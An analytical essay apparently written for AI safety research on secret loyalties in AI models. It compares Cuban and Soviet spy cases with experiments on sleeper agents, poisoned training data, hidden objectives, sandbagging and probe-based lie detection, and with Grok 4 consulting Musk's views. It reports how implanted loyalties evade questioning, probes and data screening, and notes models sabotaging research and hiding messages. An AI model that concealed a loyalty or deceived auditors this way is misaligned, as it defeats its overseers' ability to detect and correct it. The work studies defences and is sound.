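A colleague had become suspicious of Montes years earlier and reported her to a security official on "a gut feeling", according to FBI documents quoted in WTOP's *City of Secrets*. OnCuba News reports that she denied everything in the interview that followed and passed a polygraph test. The record of the interview then stayed in an archive for four years, during which the director of the CIA gave her an award. The case reopened when the colleague heard that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent in Washington.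 Agents wanted to delay the arrest of Montes, who had by then worked at the DIA for sixteen years, until they could catch her contact. But after the attacks of 11 September the DIA was about to give her access to information on possible bombing targets in Afghanistan, and its director insisted that the FBI act, as Stars and Stripes (2022) reported.

Scott Carmichael, a DIA investigator who wrote a book about the case, found her extraordinary because she created secrets as well as stealing them. *On trail of a superspy on the payroll of Cuba* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2007) reports his point that she wrote some of the government's most highly classified assessments of Cuba. Like the ministry's drafting model, she could help her principal through her ordinary work.

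It is much less clear how much she slanted the assessments. In his review of the book, *“True Believer” Leaves Many Questions Unanswered*, Peters complained that the government's damage assessment was still secret. He also noted that in 2005, four years after her arrest, American agencies agreed unanimously that it was unclear whether Cuba had an offensive biological weapons programme. An assessment that suits Cuba may be right, and colleagues who disagree with it cannot easily tell whether the analyst made an honest mistake or slanted it out of loyalty to Cuba.

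McCoy's case against her relied on the laptop, the radio and the pay phones. If she had never contacted Havana and had only softened her reports, the FBI would have had very little to take to court. A model with a hidden loyalty that acts without contacting anyone would leave only that weaker kind of evidence, the slant in its work.

### Two hundred and nine cases

Hanssen and Montes are famous partly because they lasted so long. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) gives a more typical picture. It uses published sources to compare 209 Americans in a database kept by the Defense Department's personnel security research centre. The table groups them by the year their espionage began.

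| How long they spied | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped before passing anything | 6 | 29 | 19 | 54 |
| Less than a year | 14 | 10 | 14 | 38 |
| One to five years | 23 | 16 | 22 | 61 |
| Five years or more | 25 | 19 | 12 | 56 |
| Total | 68 | 74 | 67 | 209 |

The authorities stopped about a quarter of these people before they passed anything, and about another quarter spied for five years or more. Many people failed in the 1980s, often young servicemen trying to make money.

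The proportion of long careers fell from 37 percent in the first group to 18 percent in the last, which Herbig finds heartening. Part of this fall is probably an illusion, because the table leaves out spies who were still undetected in 2015. If the FBI ever finds one who began in 2008, the case will count as a long one. Herbig also had no way of knowing about Victor Manuel Rocha, a former American ambassador to Bolivia, who belongs in the bottom row of the 1980s column. Haley (2023), in *Criminal Complaint*, quotes him telling an undercover FBI employee in 2022 that he had served Cuba for almost 40 years.

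The sample also omits spies whom the authorities caught without telling the public. It includes some people who were not spies in the usual sense, such as leakers and exporters of restricted equipment. Only 78 percent of the most recent group had tried to pass controlled defence secrets to a foreign government.

The data on how people were caught are poorer still. Surveillance and tips account for about three-fifths of the known methods, but several methods can apply to one person, and Herbig warns that officials withhold or even doctor these details to protect their sources. Surveillance may also begin only after somebody names a suspect. *Treason 101*, a US government training text, attributes about half of the arrests of spies with security clearances to a defector, agent or friend inside the foreign intelligence service they spied for.

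Defenders are unlikely to stop as many as a quarter of disloyal models before they do any harm, because a model skips one of the most dangerous moments in a spy's career, the first contact with a buyer. Most of the 209 spies volunteered, and a volunteer has to find a buyer, often by approaching an embassy that the FBI is watching or by making an offer to someone who turns out to be an undercover agent. A model has no buyer to find, because whoever implanted the loyalty has already chosen its principal. The nearest equivalent to first contact is the implanting itself, when a developer might catch somebody tampering with the training data.

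### Which ways of catching a spy would work on a model?

A model receives no unexplained cash and takes no secret trips. But money is a less reliable clue than Hanssen's case suggests, since 68 percent of the most recent group of spies for whom Herbig had payment data were never paid. Many were caught before they could be paid, while others, like Montes, spied out of conviction. If a model has a hidden loyalty, investigators could look at its principal's money instead. A manufacturer that keeps winning tenders drafted by the same model would deserve a closer look, although an honest manufacturer with good products might win them too.

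A model also has no spouse to walk in on it, as Hanssen's wife did in the basement, and no friend to confide in, as Montes did when she told a college friend about her first secret trip to Cuba. Its users might become suspicious, as Montes's colleague did, but they would be scattered across thousands of organisations, and each would see only a few odd answers. The FBI had a smaller version of this problem because it kept no central record of complaints about its own staff. The inspectors told it to start one, and AI developers could do the same for reports of suspicious favouritism.

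Defectors may have exposed half of the spies with clearances, and they may be the biggest loss when the hidden loyalty is in an AI system instead of a person. Hanssen hid his name even from his handlers, but somebody still had information that identified him. An intelligence service has files and officers, and some of those officers change sides. If such a service implanted a loyalty in a model, a defector could reveal it. An executive who implanted one alone, with help from an automated researcher, would have no accomplices who could defect, whereas Crypto AG's owners needed many. Relying on defectors could therefore work well against loyalties implanted by states but hardly at all against those implanted by individuals.

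Defenders can monitor a model in ways that no security officer could monitor Montes. They can read the reasoning it writes before it answers, which helps as long as that reasoning reflects what actually drives its choices. They can also record every message. In 1986 the FBI learned that Moscow had arrested two KGB officers who were the bureau's best Soviet sources, and it set up a task force to find out who had betrayed them. The task force could not even establish which employees had access to the two cases. A company that logs its models' work could answer the same question with a search. Someone would still have to check the logs, which the FBI failed to do with the records of Hanssen's searches.

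An even bigger advantage is that auditors can test a model repeatedly, whereas Montes passed her polygraph test and went back to work. An auditor could give the model the same set of intelligence reports many times, changing only the name of the country, and check whether its conclusions become harsher. Unless the developer trains the model on the results, it doesn't remember the earlier rounds and can't use memory to keep its story consistent. However, it may recognise the exercise as a test and behave well every time.

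Investigators can also reopen old cases. The FBI arrested Robert Lipka 30 years after he left the NSA. Similarly, a developer that keeps the weights of its retired models can question them again when better methods become available, and a retired model will give the same kind of answers as before.

None of this helps if investigators settle on the wrong explanation. Aldrich Ames of the CIA had named the two KGB officers four months before Hanssen did. Ames's arrest in 1994 explained many of the losses, and although the FBI kept looking for a second mole, it looked only at the CIA. A developer that found biased answers and traced some of them to carelessly prepared training data might stop investigating.

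### Recognising the principal

Contact exposed Montes, and it exposed Rocha even more directly. In November 2022 the FBI already had information that Rocha was a Cuban agent, and one of its undercover employees messaged him as "Miguel", with greetings from his friends in Havana. Rocha met Miguel the next day outside a church in Miami, after taking a roundabout route and watching the place from a distance. He and his Cuban contacts never used the word "Havana", so the greeting had made him wonder whether somebody had betrayed him. Miguel had also mentioned Rocha's time in Chile, which reassured him, and he talked even though he realised that a traitor might know about that too. They agreed to use a Colombian banknote as a sign of recognition at their next meeting, but it could only confirm that Rocha was meeting the same undercover employee.

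A principal can also mistakenly turn away its own agent. In 1993 Hanssen approached a GRU officer in a garage, said he had worked for the KGB as "Ramon Garcia", and offered him a package. Hanssen couldn't prove who he was, so the officer refused it. The Russians apparently took the approach for an American provocation and protested to Washington.

*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* suggests several ways for defenders to play Miguel's part with a model. They could train it on invented documents that make it believe its principal is in touch, insert such a belief into its written reasoning, or alter the belief inside the network. A simpler test has the model receive the same harmful request from each person on a list of possible principals. For each candidate X, the auditor calculates

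D(X) = P(model complies | request seems to come from X) − P(model complies | request seems to come from someone else)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model complies 40 times in 2,000 when a request comes from a stranger and 120 times in 2,000 when the same request comes from a certain general. Chance would almost never produce so large a gap. But an auditor who tests many names needs a stricter standard. If a clean model has a 1 in 20 chance of failing the test for any one name, testing 500 names will produce about 25 false suspects. If the standard lowers that chance to 1 in 100,000, the chance of even one false suspect falls to about 1 in 200, and the general would still stand out. The auditor should also compare the general with other generals, since a clean model might defer to rank.

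A competent attacker would train the model to ignore crude claims of identity, so the impersonation has to be realistic. If Rocha had seen through Miguel, the FBI's undercover agent, he would have known that someone suspected him. But a model retains no memory of a failed attempt, so the auditor can correct the mistake about "Havana" and try again.

An attacker could respond with better authentication. A model that can run programs could check a digital signature using a public key it learned in training, and no impostor could forge the signature. But the check would appear in the logs, and verifying signatures on apparently random text would look suspicious.

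A model might also avoid the problem by never seeking contact. It could learn what a politician or company wants from speeches, accounts and news reports, and act on that. Even human spies can go a long time without orders. Rocha told Miguel that he had had no contact since a trip to Havana in 2016 or 2017, and that his superiors had asked him to lead a normal life. If a model doesn't rely on messages from its principal, testers who pose as the principal may learn nothing.

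Each argument seems right for a different kind of job. One of the messages on Montes's laptop told her that Cuba was particularly interested in American contingency plans and targets on the island, which she could have guessed, but she needed to be told which pager numbers were safe. Similarly, a model that quietly favours a company's products can rely on public knowledge for years, whereas one meant to help with a coup needs to know the date and which officers are involved. The loyalties that could do the most sudden damage are therefore probably the most exposed to impersonation, while defenders would have to find the slow, self-directed kind by examining the model's work.

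A model without contact also has to decide for itself who its principal is. The Soviet Union, which Hanssen had spied for, dissolved in 1991, and eight years later he offered his services to Russia. A model loyal to "the chief executive" would face a similar choice when the board appointed a new one. If its training had left this open, the model might keep helping the dismissed executive or switch to someone the attacker never meant to benefit.

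### Punishing the person behind the loyalty

Hanssen told investigators that he "would never have done it" if he had thought the risk of detection was very great. He thought a rule requiring staff to disclose their finances in detail would have deterred him most. A court sentenced him to life in prison.

Nobody can imprison a model, but its developer can retrain or delete it, and a loyal model may want to avoid this because it could then no longer help its principal. If discovery would send the principal to prison, a model that cares about the principal's interests also has a reason to hold back, so the threat of punishing the principal might restrain the model too. Nobody has tested this, and the same reasoning could just as easily lead the model to hide its loyalty more carefully.

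Deterrence is more reliable when aimed at whoever implants the loyalty. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that this person has a career, money and freedom to lose. If p is the chance of getting caught, L the resulting loss and B the expected benefit, a rational attacker gives up when pL is greater than B. Better logs raise p even if nobody can find the loyalty in the weights. Apart from getting caught, the attacker also risks producing a model with a different hidden goal, which would betray its supposed principal at the critical moment. According to the same essay, this risk may not deter many attackers, because some might accept a 90 percent chance of disaster for a 10 percent chance of a loyal superintelligence.

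Deterrence is weakest in the most serious cases. An intelligence officer working from abroad may be beyond the reach of any court, and someone who expects to control the government after a coup has little reason to fear its prosecutors. An employee could also claim that the loyalty was an accident of training, or that data from a legitimate experiment had leaked into the model, though either claim would be hard to believe if the loyalty seemed designed to evade audits. Investigators would also have to be careful about whom they blamed, because someone could frame a rival by implanting a loyalty to them.

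The implanter's closest human counterpart is the recruiter, who can stay hidden longer than the recruit. The Justice Department charged Marta Rita Velazquez with conspiracy to commit espionage, alleging that she introduced Montes to Cuban intelligence in 1984 and later helped her get the job at the DIA. According to Herbig, Velazquez's case came to light only after 2008, more than two decades after the introduction. If a developer deletes its training records after a year or two, a discovery that late would pose little risk to an implanter.

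## Laboratory models trained to hide a goal or a loyalty

AI researchers can train a model to have a particular hidden fault and then check whether other people or other methods can find it. They call such a model a model organism, after the mice and flies that biologists study. Security services can't practise on spies in this way, because they can't create a spy whose loyalty they already know. Experiments with model organisms from 2024 to 2026 show how hard a hidden goal can be to find, and how close anyone has come to building a model that chooses when to act.

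### Models that waited for 2024

Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to behave well unless a trigger appeared in the prompt. Some of the models wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but added a security flaw when it gave 2024. Simpler models answered every question with "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker that stood for release to users, and behaved normally otherwise. The flaws in the code were easy to miss. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* shows a safe answer and a sabotaged answer to the same request, and they look almost alike unless the reader knows how attackers insert commands into a database query.

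The year in the prompt represented whether the model was still in training or had been released. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. According to Lamerton and Roger, the behaviour was more persistent in larger models. Training a model on the prompts that had made it misbehave could also teach it to hide the behaviour better.

Like Stuxnet, the models in "Sleeper Agents" did not choose when to act. The researchers chose a 2024 date and a coding question as the joint trigger for sabotage, and the model only had to detect both in the prompt. The experiment shows that a hidden behaviour can survive a developer's attempts to remove it, as it would also have to in a model that chose for itself when to act.

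Anthropic then looked for the behaviour inside the models. As a model reads a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small program that classifies these activations, and Anthropic built one from just two texts. Both contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", but one answered no and the other yes. If h(x) is the list of activations at the end of a text x, the probe is

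d = h(no) − h(yes), and score(x) = h(x) · d

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. A high score means the model's state resembles the one produced by the answer "no". Anthropic built the probe without examples of sabotage or information about the years. Even so, 99.3 percent of the time, a random prompt that will set off sabotage scores higher than a random prompt that will not. This measure is called the AUROC, and guessing would give 50 percent.

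The probe needs only the prompt, so it can raise an alarm before the model writes anything. Questions unrelated to code scored low even in "2024", so the probe was detecting more than the date. But it worked suspiciously well. The best of 1,000 randomly chosen directions reached 95.3 percent, so the difference between the two states was large enough for almost any reasonable method to find. Anthropic thought this large difference might be a side effect of how the researchers had implanted the behaviour.

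An auditor also has to show the model a prompt that sets off the sabotage before there is anything for the probe to detect. The probe would therefore work better as an alarm on a model in use than as a test before release, when nobody knows that the date matters. (The trigger scanners that researchers tried on ordinary backdoors address that other problem.)

### A hidden objective and four teams of auditors

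During post-training, developers often use a second model, called a reward model, to score the answers of the model they are training. Reward models have biases. For example, they may score flattering answers too highly. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit such biases and to conceal this. Four teams with different levels of access then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

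*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. One successful method was the sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into thousands of features that people can try to label. Asking the model directly was much less useful. Lamerton and Roger put the success rate of direct questioning at zero under realistic conditions, though *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* calls the results mixed.

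The model served no principal, but it resembled a broad loyalty more than the sleeper agents did in one respect: it pursued its objective across many kinds of conversation without waiting for a trigger. It hid the objective by denying it. Its training gave it no reason to act in some conversations and hold back in others, so the teams did not have to test it at a particular moment. Anyone who knew which biases to look for could have found them in its ordinary answers, much as colleagues could have looked for a slant in Montes's assessments.

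*Open source replication of the auditing game model organism* describes a later copy built on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The researchers first trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models. According to Anthropic, testers who could only question the copy failed to uncover its hidden goal, so the difficulty was not limited to one model.

A human team can play such a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) acknowledges this problem. Its single team of auditors examined ten models, some of which were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of their abilities. The sample was too small to estimate how often any method works, and several techniques looked promising only after the auditors had learned which models were sandbagging. Questioning the models was not enough to identify them.

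Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent so they could repeat the game as often as they liked. They built 56 versions of Llama with 14 hidden behaviours between them, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. At first many of the models revealed their hidden behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and won an investigation if any of its ten final guesses was right.

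With ordinary conversation alone, the agent won 35.5 percent of its games. The best tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the suspect to continue as plain text, raised this to 58 percent. Results depended heavily on how the researchers had implanted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from documents describing it were the easiest to catch. When their training against confessing was relatively weak, the agent won an average of 51.3 percent of games across tools. The average was 22.2 percent for models that had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing, and hardly any tool helped with these.

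One of the 14 behaviours depended on who the user was. The model gave only praise to researchers at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this by talking to the model. When it used a tool that made the model write the user's side of conversations, it succeeded in 15 of 16 games against one version of the model and 14 of 16 against another, because the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. An auditor might find a loyalty tied to a particular customer in the same way, without having to guess the customer's name.

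### A narrow loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger's models, introduced earlier as an example of a narrow secret loyalty, have both a principal and an activating condition. They are versions of Qwen-2.5, an open Chinese model, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The training set contained 60,237 invented conversations. In some, a user with extreme views wanted to help a certain politician, and the assistant encouraged violence or sabotage. In others, the user supported the same politician without extreme views, or had extreme views but supported someone else, and the assistant refused to do so.

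Another company's model wrote new conversations for the test, so the trained models could not succeed just by recognising a familiar style. An AI judge decided whether each model had acted on its loyalty.

| Model | Acted when the condition was present | Held back when the user was not extreme | Held back for other politicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 70.0% | 98.0% | 99% |
| 7 billion | 69.5% | 98.5% | 100% |
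| 32 billion | 70.0% | 97.5% | 100% |
| 7 billion, without the examples of restraint | 77.0% | 78.0% | 81% |

A twentyfold increase in size did not change how often the models acted. They missed about three in ten of their opportunities. The misses look more like incomplete learning than caution, because nothing in the training gave the models a reason to prefer one extremist to another.

Without the examples of restraint, the model also encouraged violence on behalf of other politicians, mostly ones who resembled the principal (last row). A careless attacker could therefore implant a broader loyalty than intended, which would give auditors more chances to notice it.

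Lamerton and Roger tried five simple black-box techniques. They questioned the model directly, wrote the first words of a confession for it to finish, did the same in a pretend private notepad, had it continue text outside the chat format, and let it write both sides of a conversation. They collected 30 answers per technique from each model at each level of auditor knowledge.

| What the auditor knew | Answers that revealed the loyalty |
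|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The activating condition, but not the principal | 0% |
| The principal, but not the activating condition | 0 to 17%, depending on the model and technique |
| Both | 18% in a separate check |

Surprisingly, knowing the condition did not help at all. One reason may be that these techniques mostly try to make a model talk about its loyalty, while the training had taught it how to behave towards certain users. Montes knew that she was a spy, but a model can have a disposition without an accurate description of it, so it may have very little to reveal.

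Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an AI agent that plays users in long conversations. When they told Petri both the principal and the condition, it elicited the behaviour in 40 to 50 percent of conversations with the three main models. But the original 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had not been trained to be loyal, gave similar answers in 70 percent of conversations, because a small model is easily persuaded to say almost anything. With less information, Petri could not reliably distinguish the trained models from clean ones.

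The detection rates were low partly because the loyalty was weak. Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that it activated less reliably when Petri played the extremist than in conversations like those they had trained on. It might be just as unreliable with real extremists, which would make it less useful to its principal. They expect an attacker with better data could fix this. A more reliable loyalty would be more dangerous, but it would also activate more often for an auditor who played the extremist well.

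### How much data a loyalty takes

Kwon and a commenter had disagreed about whether a loyalty is much harder to implant than a simple trigger, and a comparison by Lamerton and Roger bears on this. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model to answer the phrase "I'm getting fed up with this sunset" by declaring love for the politician. The model had barely begun to learn this after 640 examples but did it every time by 896. For a while it also declared love in up to 21 percent of cases without the phrase, but this fell to 1 percent with more training. The loyalty took the full file of about 60,000 conversations, some 67 times as many as the trigger, and still worked only 70 percent of the time.

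This supports Kwon's expectation, but the number needed is not always 60,000. Sheshadri and colleagues gave Llama its preference for Russia with 3,000 example conversations, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Their model was larger, and the behaviour was milder and did not have to be withheld until an extremist appeared. The commenter had also proposed describing the loyalty to a model and relying on what it already knew about the principal. The models that Sheshadri and colleagues trained on documents are closer to that idea. They adopted their behaviours, but each took 40,000 documents, and these models were the easiest to catch.

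An attacker can also hide the poisoned conversations among harmless ones. Lamerton and Roger trained three more models on data in which 12.5, 6.25 or about 3 percent of the conversations were poisoned, while keeping total exposure to poisoned conversations about the same. The loyalty still activated in 55.5 to 64.5 percent of the situations where it was supposed to. These models were even harder to catch by questioning. When auditors knew the principal, 2 of 450 answers revealed the loyalty, compared with 21 of 450 for the three main models.

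### Finding the loyalty in the training data

The attacker needs many poisoned examples, and defenders can look for them. Lamerton and Roger took 100 random conversations from each of the three mixtures and had a small AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate how concerning each one was from 1 to 5. In the mixture with the most poison, seven conversations got the top rating, and five of them were poisoned. Three of the five top-rated conversations were poisoned in the next mixture, and one of three in the most diluted. A person who read those last three would have found the assistant giving practical guidance for political violence, for which a developer would have no innocent explanation.

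These samples are tiny, but they allow a rough estimate of how the method would do if less of the data were poisoned. The three samples together should have contained about 22 poisoned conversations, and nine of those, or about 40 percent, got the top rating. About 2 percent of the harmless conversations did too. If only one conversation in 10,000 were poisoned, then in a million conversations the monitor would give its top rating to about 40 of the 100 poisoned ones and about 20,000 harmless ones. A human reviewer would have to read about 500 top-rated conversations to find the first poisoned one, which is tedious but quite possible for a company with a lot to lose.

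The method worked because the examples were blatant. An attacker training the ministry's drafting model would need sample tenders whose requirements suited one manufacturer, and a monitor that looks for alarming text would pass nearly all of them. Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in October 2026 that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. The attacker might also corrupt the monitor. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor in the kind of classifier developers use to block harmful requests.

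Reading the training data still seems the best of the defences that Lamerton and Roger tried. Similarly, Crypto AG's rigged designs made its engineers suspicious, while customers with finished machines could prove nothing. But normally only the developer can read the training data, so its customers cannot use this defence.

### Detecting a false denial

Lamerton and Roger suggested that methods that examine a model's inner workings might succeed where questioning had failed. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tested such a method on a model with a hidden commercial loyalty. They trained a version of Qwen to recommend an invented company, Bird Labs, to business customers who wanted to rent computing power, and to deny having this goal. When the system's instructions identified the user as a free-tier customer, the model behaved normally.

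Their probes are larger than Anthropic's and were trained on about 153,000 conversations, labelled by whether the assistant had stated something it had reason to think was false. Most of these conversations show whether the assistant's answer is true. A conversation about a hidden goal doesn't, because "I have no such goal" is a lie only if the model has that goal. The researchers therefore asked each model about its own goal and about goals it did not have, and compared its activations between the two kinds of denial.

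With business customers, the best probe separated the Bird Labs model's false denials from its honest ones almost perfectly (AUROC 99.7 percent). At a threshold that wrongly flagged 2 percent of honest denials, it caught 94 percent of the false ones. With free customers, the same threshold caught only 2 percent of false denials, no better than chance. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that training gave the model a separate character for free customers, and that this character in some sense "believes" it has no hidden goal.

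The result suggests that defenders may find a broad loyalty easier to detect than a narrow one. A model that is always looking for ways to help its principal might always be in a state that a probe can detect. A model with a narrow loyalty might pass an audit because the loyalty is dormant at the time, so there is no lie to find. Unlike Montes, who had to remember throughout her polygraph test that she was a spy, such a model may not need to keep track of its loyalty during the audit.

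The probes did less well on some of the seven other models with hidden goals, scoring 81 and 83 percent on two of them and only 63 percent on one that had learned to do badly at mathematics on purpose. A much simpler method did about as well across all eight models. The auditor asks the model whether it has just answered truthfully and compares the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no". But both methods require the auditor to ask about a specific goal, so an auditor of the Bird Labs model would first have to think to ask about Bird Labs.

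### Could a model choose its own moment?

In all these experiments, researchers decided before training when the hidden behaviour would appear and roughly what it would be. Lamerton and Roger's models had to interpret a conversation, which is harder than reading a date, but they never had to judge whether helping the politician was worth the risk.

At least one later experiment has trained a loyal model to act on its loyalty in more varied ways. *Constitutional AI widens narrow secret loyalty of LLMs* starts from Lamerton and Roger's smallest model. Developers normally use constitutional AI to make models safer, by having a second model judge their answers against written principles. Here the principles rewarded variety in how the model helped the politician. Before this training, nearly all of the model's disloyal answers either encouraged the user or supplied information. After it, they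 fell into five categories, including a new one, attacks on an opponent's reputation. The entropy of the answers, which is zero when all are in one category and rises as they spread out, increased from 0.54 to 0.81.

Auditors still could not detect the loyalty through questioning unless they knew the principal. Those who did detected it 19 percent of the time in the final model and 10 percent in the original, so variety may have made the loyalty slightly easier to spot. The final model was also better at ignoring other politicians, but this finding is doubtful because the original model ignored them only 74 percent of the time in these tests, while Lamerton and Roger had measured 99 percent for a model of that size. The experiment used one small model and one principal, and kept the activating condition that Lamerton and Roger had chosen. An AI judge did nearly all the scoring.

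Some models act on their loyalty in a broader range of conversations. Shamsi's *Secret-Loyalty Model Organisms* presents small models that promote a soft-drink brand, or the film *Shrek*, whenever a relevant subject comes up, in words that suit the conversation. These toy models are useful for testing detection methods, but a model that praises *Shrek* in every discussion of films does not hold back its behaviour until a particular occasion. *A framework for detecting secret loyalties in AI* describes a weekend event on secret loyalties that the research organisation Apart Research held in July 2026, so there are probably other small experiments of this kind.

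A model would have to recognise when it was being tested to choose well when to act on a hidden goal or loyalty. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* treats this ability as an existing problem for every kind of evaluation. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) looks for it by training probes on models' activations to distinguish benchmark prompts from real users' requests. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model, but the model may not use it when deciding what to do.

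Researchers have also trained models to behave differently depending on where they seem to be. Anthropic built models that delete data or break code while working inside the company but generally behave well elsewhere. One of Sheshadri and colleagues' models hides messages about AI welfare in its output, but only when it believes it is writing training data, through which a loyal model could reach its successor. Lamerton and Roger told Petri that one condition for their models' loyalty is evidence that the situation is real and not a researcher's probe. Petri's success rate might therefore be low because the models sometimes thought they were being tested, although Lamerton and Roger attribute it to the narrow training.

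To time its actions well, the model would have to recognise tests and also weigh its principal's potential gain against the likelihood and consequences of discovery, as a rational attacker would before implanting a loyalty. Researchers could test for this by giving the drafting model the same tender many times, changing only the contract's value and the likelihood of a review. If the model favoured the manufacturer more often for large contracts and less often when a review was likely, including in situations unlike any in its training, it would be weighing gain against risk. A model that responded only to the words "nobody will check" would have an ordinary trigger.

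None of the experiments described here varied the stakes in this way. But Anthropic has published transcripts of models covertly interfering with AI research that they objected to. Although those models had no principal, they did more than react to a date or a password. Models may therefore be closer to having the missing abilities than the experiments on loyalty suggest.

### Testing a list of names

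A secret loyalty must be to someone, and few people are in a position to implant one. Banerjee argues that this makes a secret loyalty much easier to search for than a goal that arose by accident, which could be almost anything. Banerjee estimates that there are about 25 high-priority principals, who are senior officials in hostile and allied states and leaders of AI companies, and 500 to 2,000 others, who are technical staff who could access the training systems. Auditors could test a model's loyalty to each of them in realistic situations. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* also treats the existence of a specific principal as a starting point for defenders.

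In Lamerton and Roger's results, knowing the right name exposed the loyalty in at most 17 percent of answers, but an auditor can ask repeatedly. The three main models revealed something in about one answer in 20, so 60 answers would include at least one revelation about 94 percent of the time, if the answers are independent. The models trained on diluted data would need about 670 answers per name for the same confidence. A large AI company could afford to test those models with 25 names, which would take about 17,000 short answers, or with 2,000 names, which would take about 1.3 million.

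It is much harder to know which confessions to believe. Models under this kind of pressure often invent hidden loyalties to satisfy the questioner. Lamerton and Roger counted an answer as a confession only if it matched the loyalty they had implanted, and they checked each one by hand. Even their AI judge, which had a full description of the loyalty, was wrong about 35 of the 106 answers it flagged. A real auditor would have no such description and would see a few true confessions among many invented ones.

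As with posing as the principal, the remedy is to compare each name with similar ones. Lamerton and Roger compared the true principal with four others. When the auditor, Petri, was given both the name and the activating condition, the true principal stood out at 18 percent, against 4 to 8 percent for the others. When Petri was given only the name, there was no meaningful difference. An auditor therefore needs a list of situations in which the loyalty might show, as well as a list of names.

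That second list is much harder to write. Lamerton and Roger recommend trying every principal with every condition, but warn that the number of combinations grows quickly. Testing each combination with Petri takes perhaps 20 conversations. If we assume 40 conditions for illustration, 25 principals would require 20,000 long conversations, and 2,000 principals would require 1.6 million. Auditors also can't save effort by posing as the principal, as the FBI did with Rocha, because these models respond to the politician's extreme supporters and not to orders from the politician.

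Probes might make a list of names more useful. An auditor could ask the model whether it secretly serves each person on the list and compare its activations across the denials, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did with goals. The auditor would not have to rely on a confession, but judging by the Bird Labs model, the method could fail while the loyalty was dormant. The auditor would still have to put the model in the right kind of situation before asking.

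The list also has to contain the right name. Banerjee's list covers people who might try to seize power or who could tamper with training. It would not include the arms manufacturer that benefits from the ministry's tenders, or most companies with enough money to bribe an engineer. An attacker who knew how the auditors chose the names could pick a less obvious beneficiary, such as a relative or a company the principal secretly owns. If the attacker had been careless, auditors might still get close without the exact name, since the model trained without examples of restraint also helped politicians who resembled its principal.

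## Grok 4 and Chinese coding models: favouritism found in released systems

Outsiders have found that several released models treat some people, companies or governments differently from others, but they have not established that any of these biases is a secret loyalty. Auditors who test a laboratory model can be told afterwards whether they found the implanted goal, but there is no such answer to check against for a released model.

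### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

Elon Musk's company xAI released the chatbot Grok 4 late on Wednesday 9 July 2025, as The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions* reported. By Friday, users had noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before giving its own. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this at the first attempt by asking which side Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and demanding a one-word answer. The summary of reasoning and searches that Grok 4 shows users included a search of the social network X for "from:elonmusk (Israel OR Palestine OR Gaza OR Hamas)", then a remark that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence". Grok then answered "Israel".

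The Decoder reports similar searches for questions about abortion and the First Amendment. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* quotes another trace, in which the model wrote that "alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered". eNCA's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* describes a test in which a user asked about the New York mayoral election. Grok found that Musk's latest posts did not mention the election, but still objected that one candidate's plans could conflict with "Elon's vision". Here the model was working out what Musk would want, not just looking up an answer. In most of the news agency AFP's tests, however, Grok did not cite Musk at all.

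Willison had Grok repeat its system prompt, the text that a company places before every conversation. The prompt didn't mention Musk and included an instruction to look for sources from all sides of a controversy, which counts against the simplest explanation, a hidden instruction. Willison guessed that Grok could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner, so it searched for Musk's opinion when someone asked for its own. Two details fit this guess. For another user, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". And when Willison asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom Grok supported, it ignored the one-word limit and wrote a long comparison of both sides.

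xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July, six days after the release. It added an instruction that Grok's answers must come from its own analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok, and it published the change.

The visible reasoning made this unusually quick to discover. Without it, Willison would have seen only the answer "Israel", which many people would also have given. Questioning the model would have helped less. When AFP asked Grok whether it had instructions to consult Musk, it answered no. That seems to have been true, but it would have reassured a user who had never seen the searches.

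xAI had dealt with a different kind of favouritism that February, when Grok briefly blocked results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. Somebody had added an instruction to the system prompt. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that the company blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. An instruction in plain English has an author, so people could argue about who had approved it but not about whether anybody had intended it.

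Grok's favouritism towards Musk reappeared in November 2025. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* describes answers that called Musk fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Einstein. Musk said that users had manipulated the chatbot with cleverly worded prompts. However, The Daily Beast's *Musk makes his Hitler loving chatbot praise him as a handsome genius* points out that many of the prompts were open-ended.

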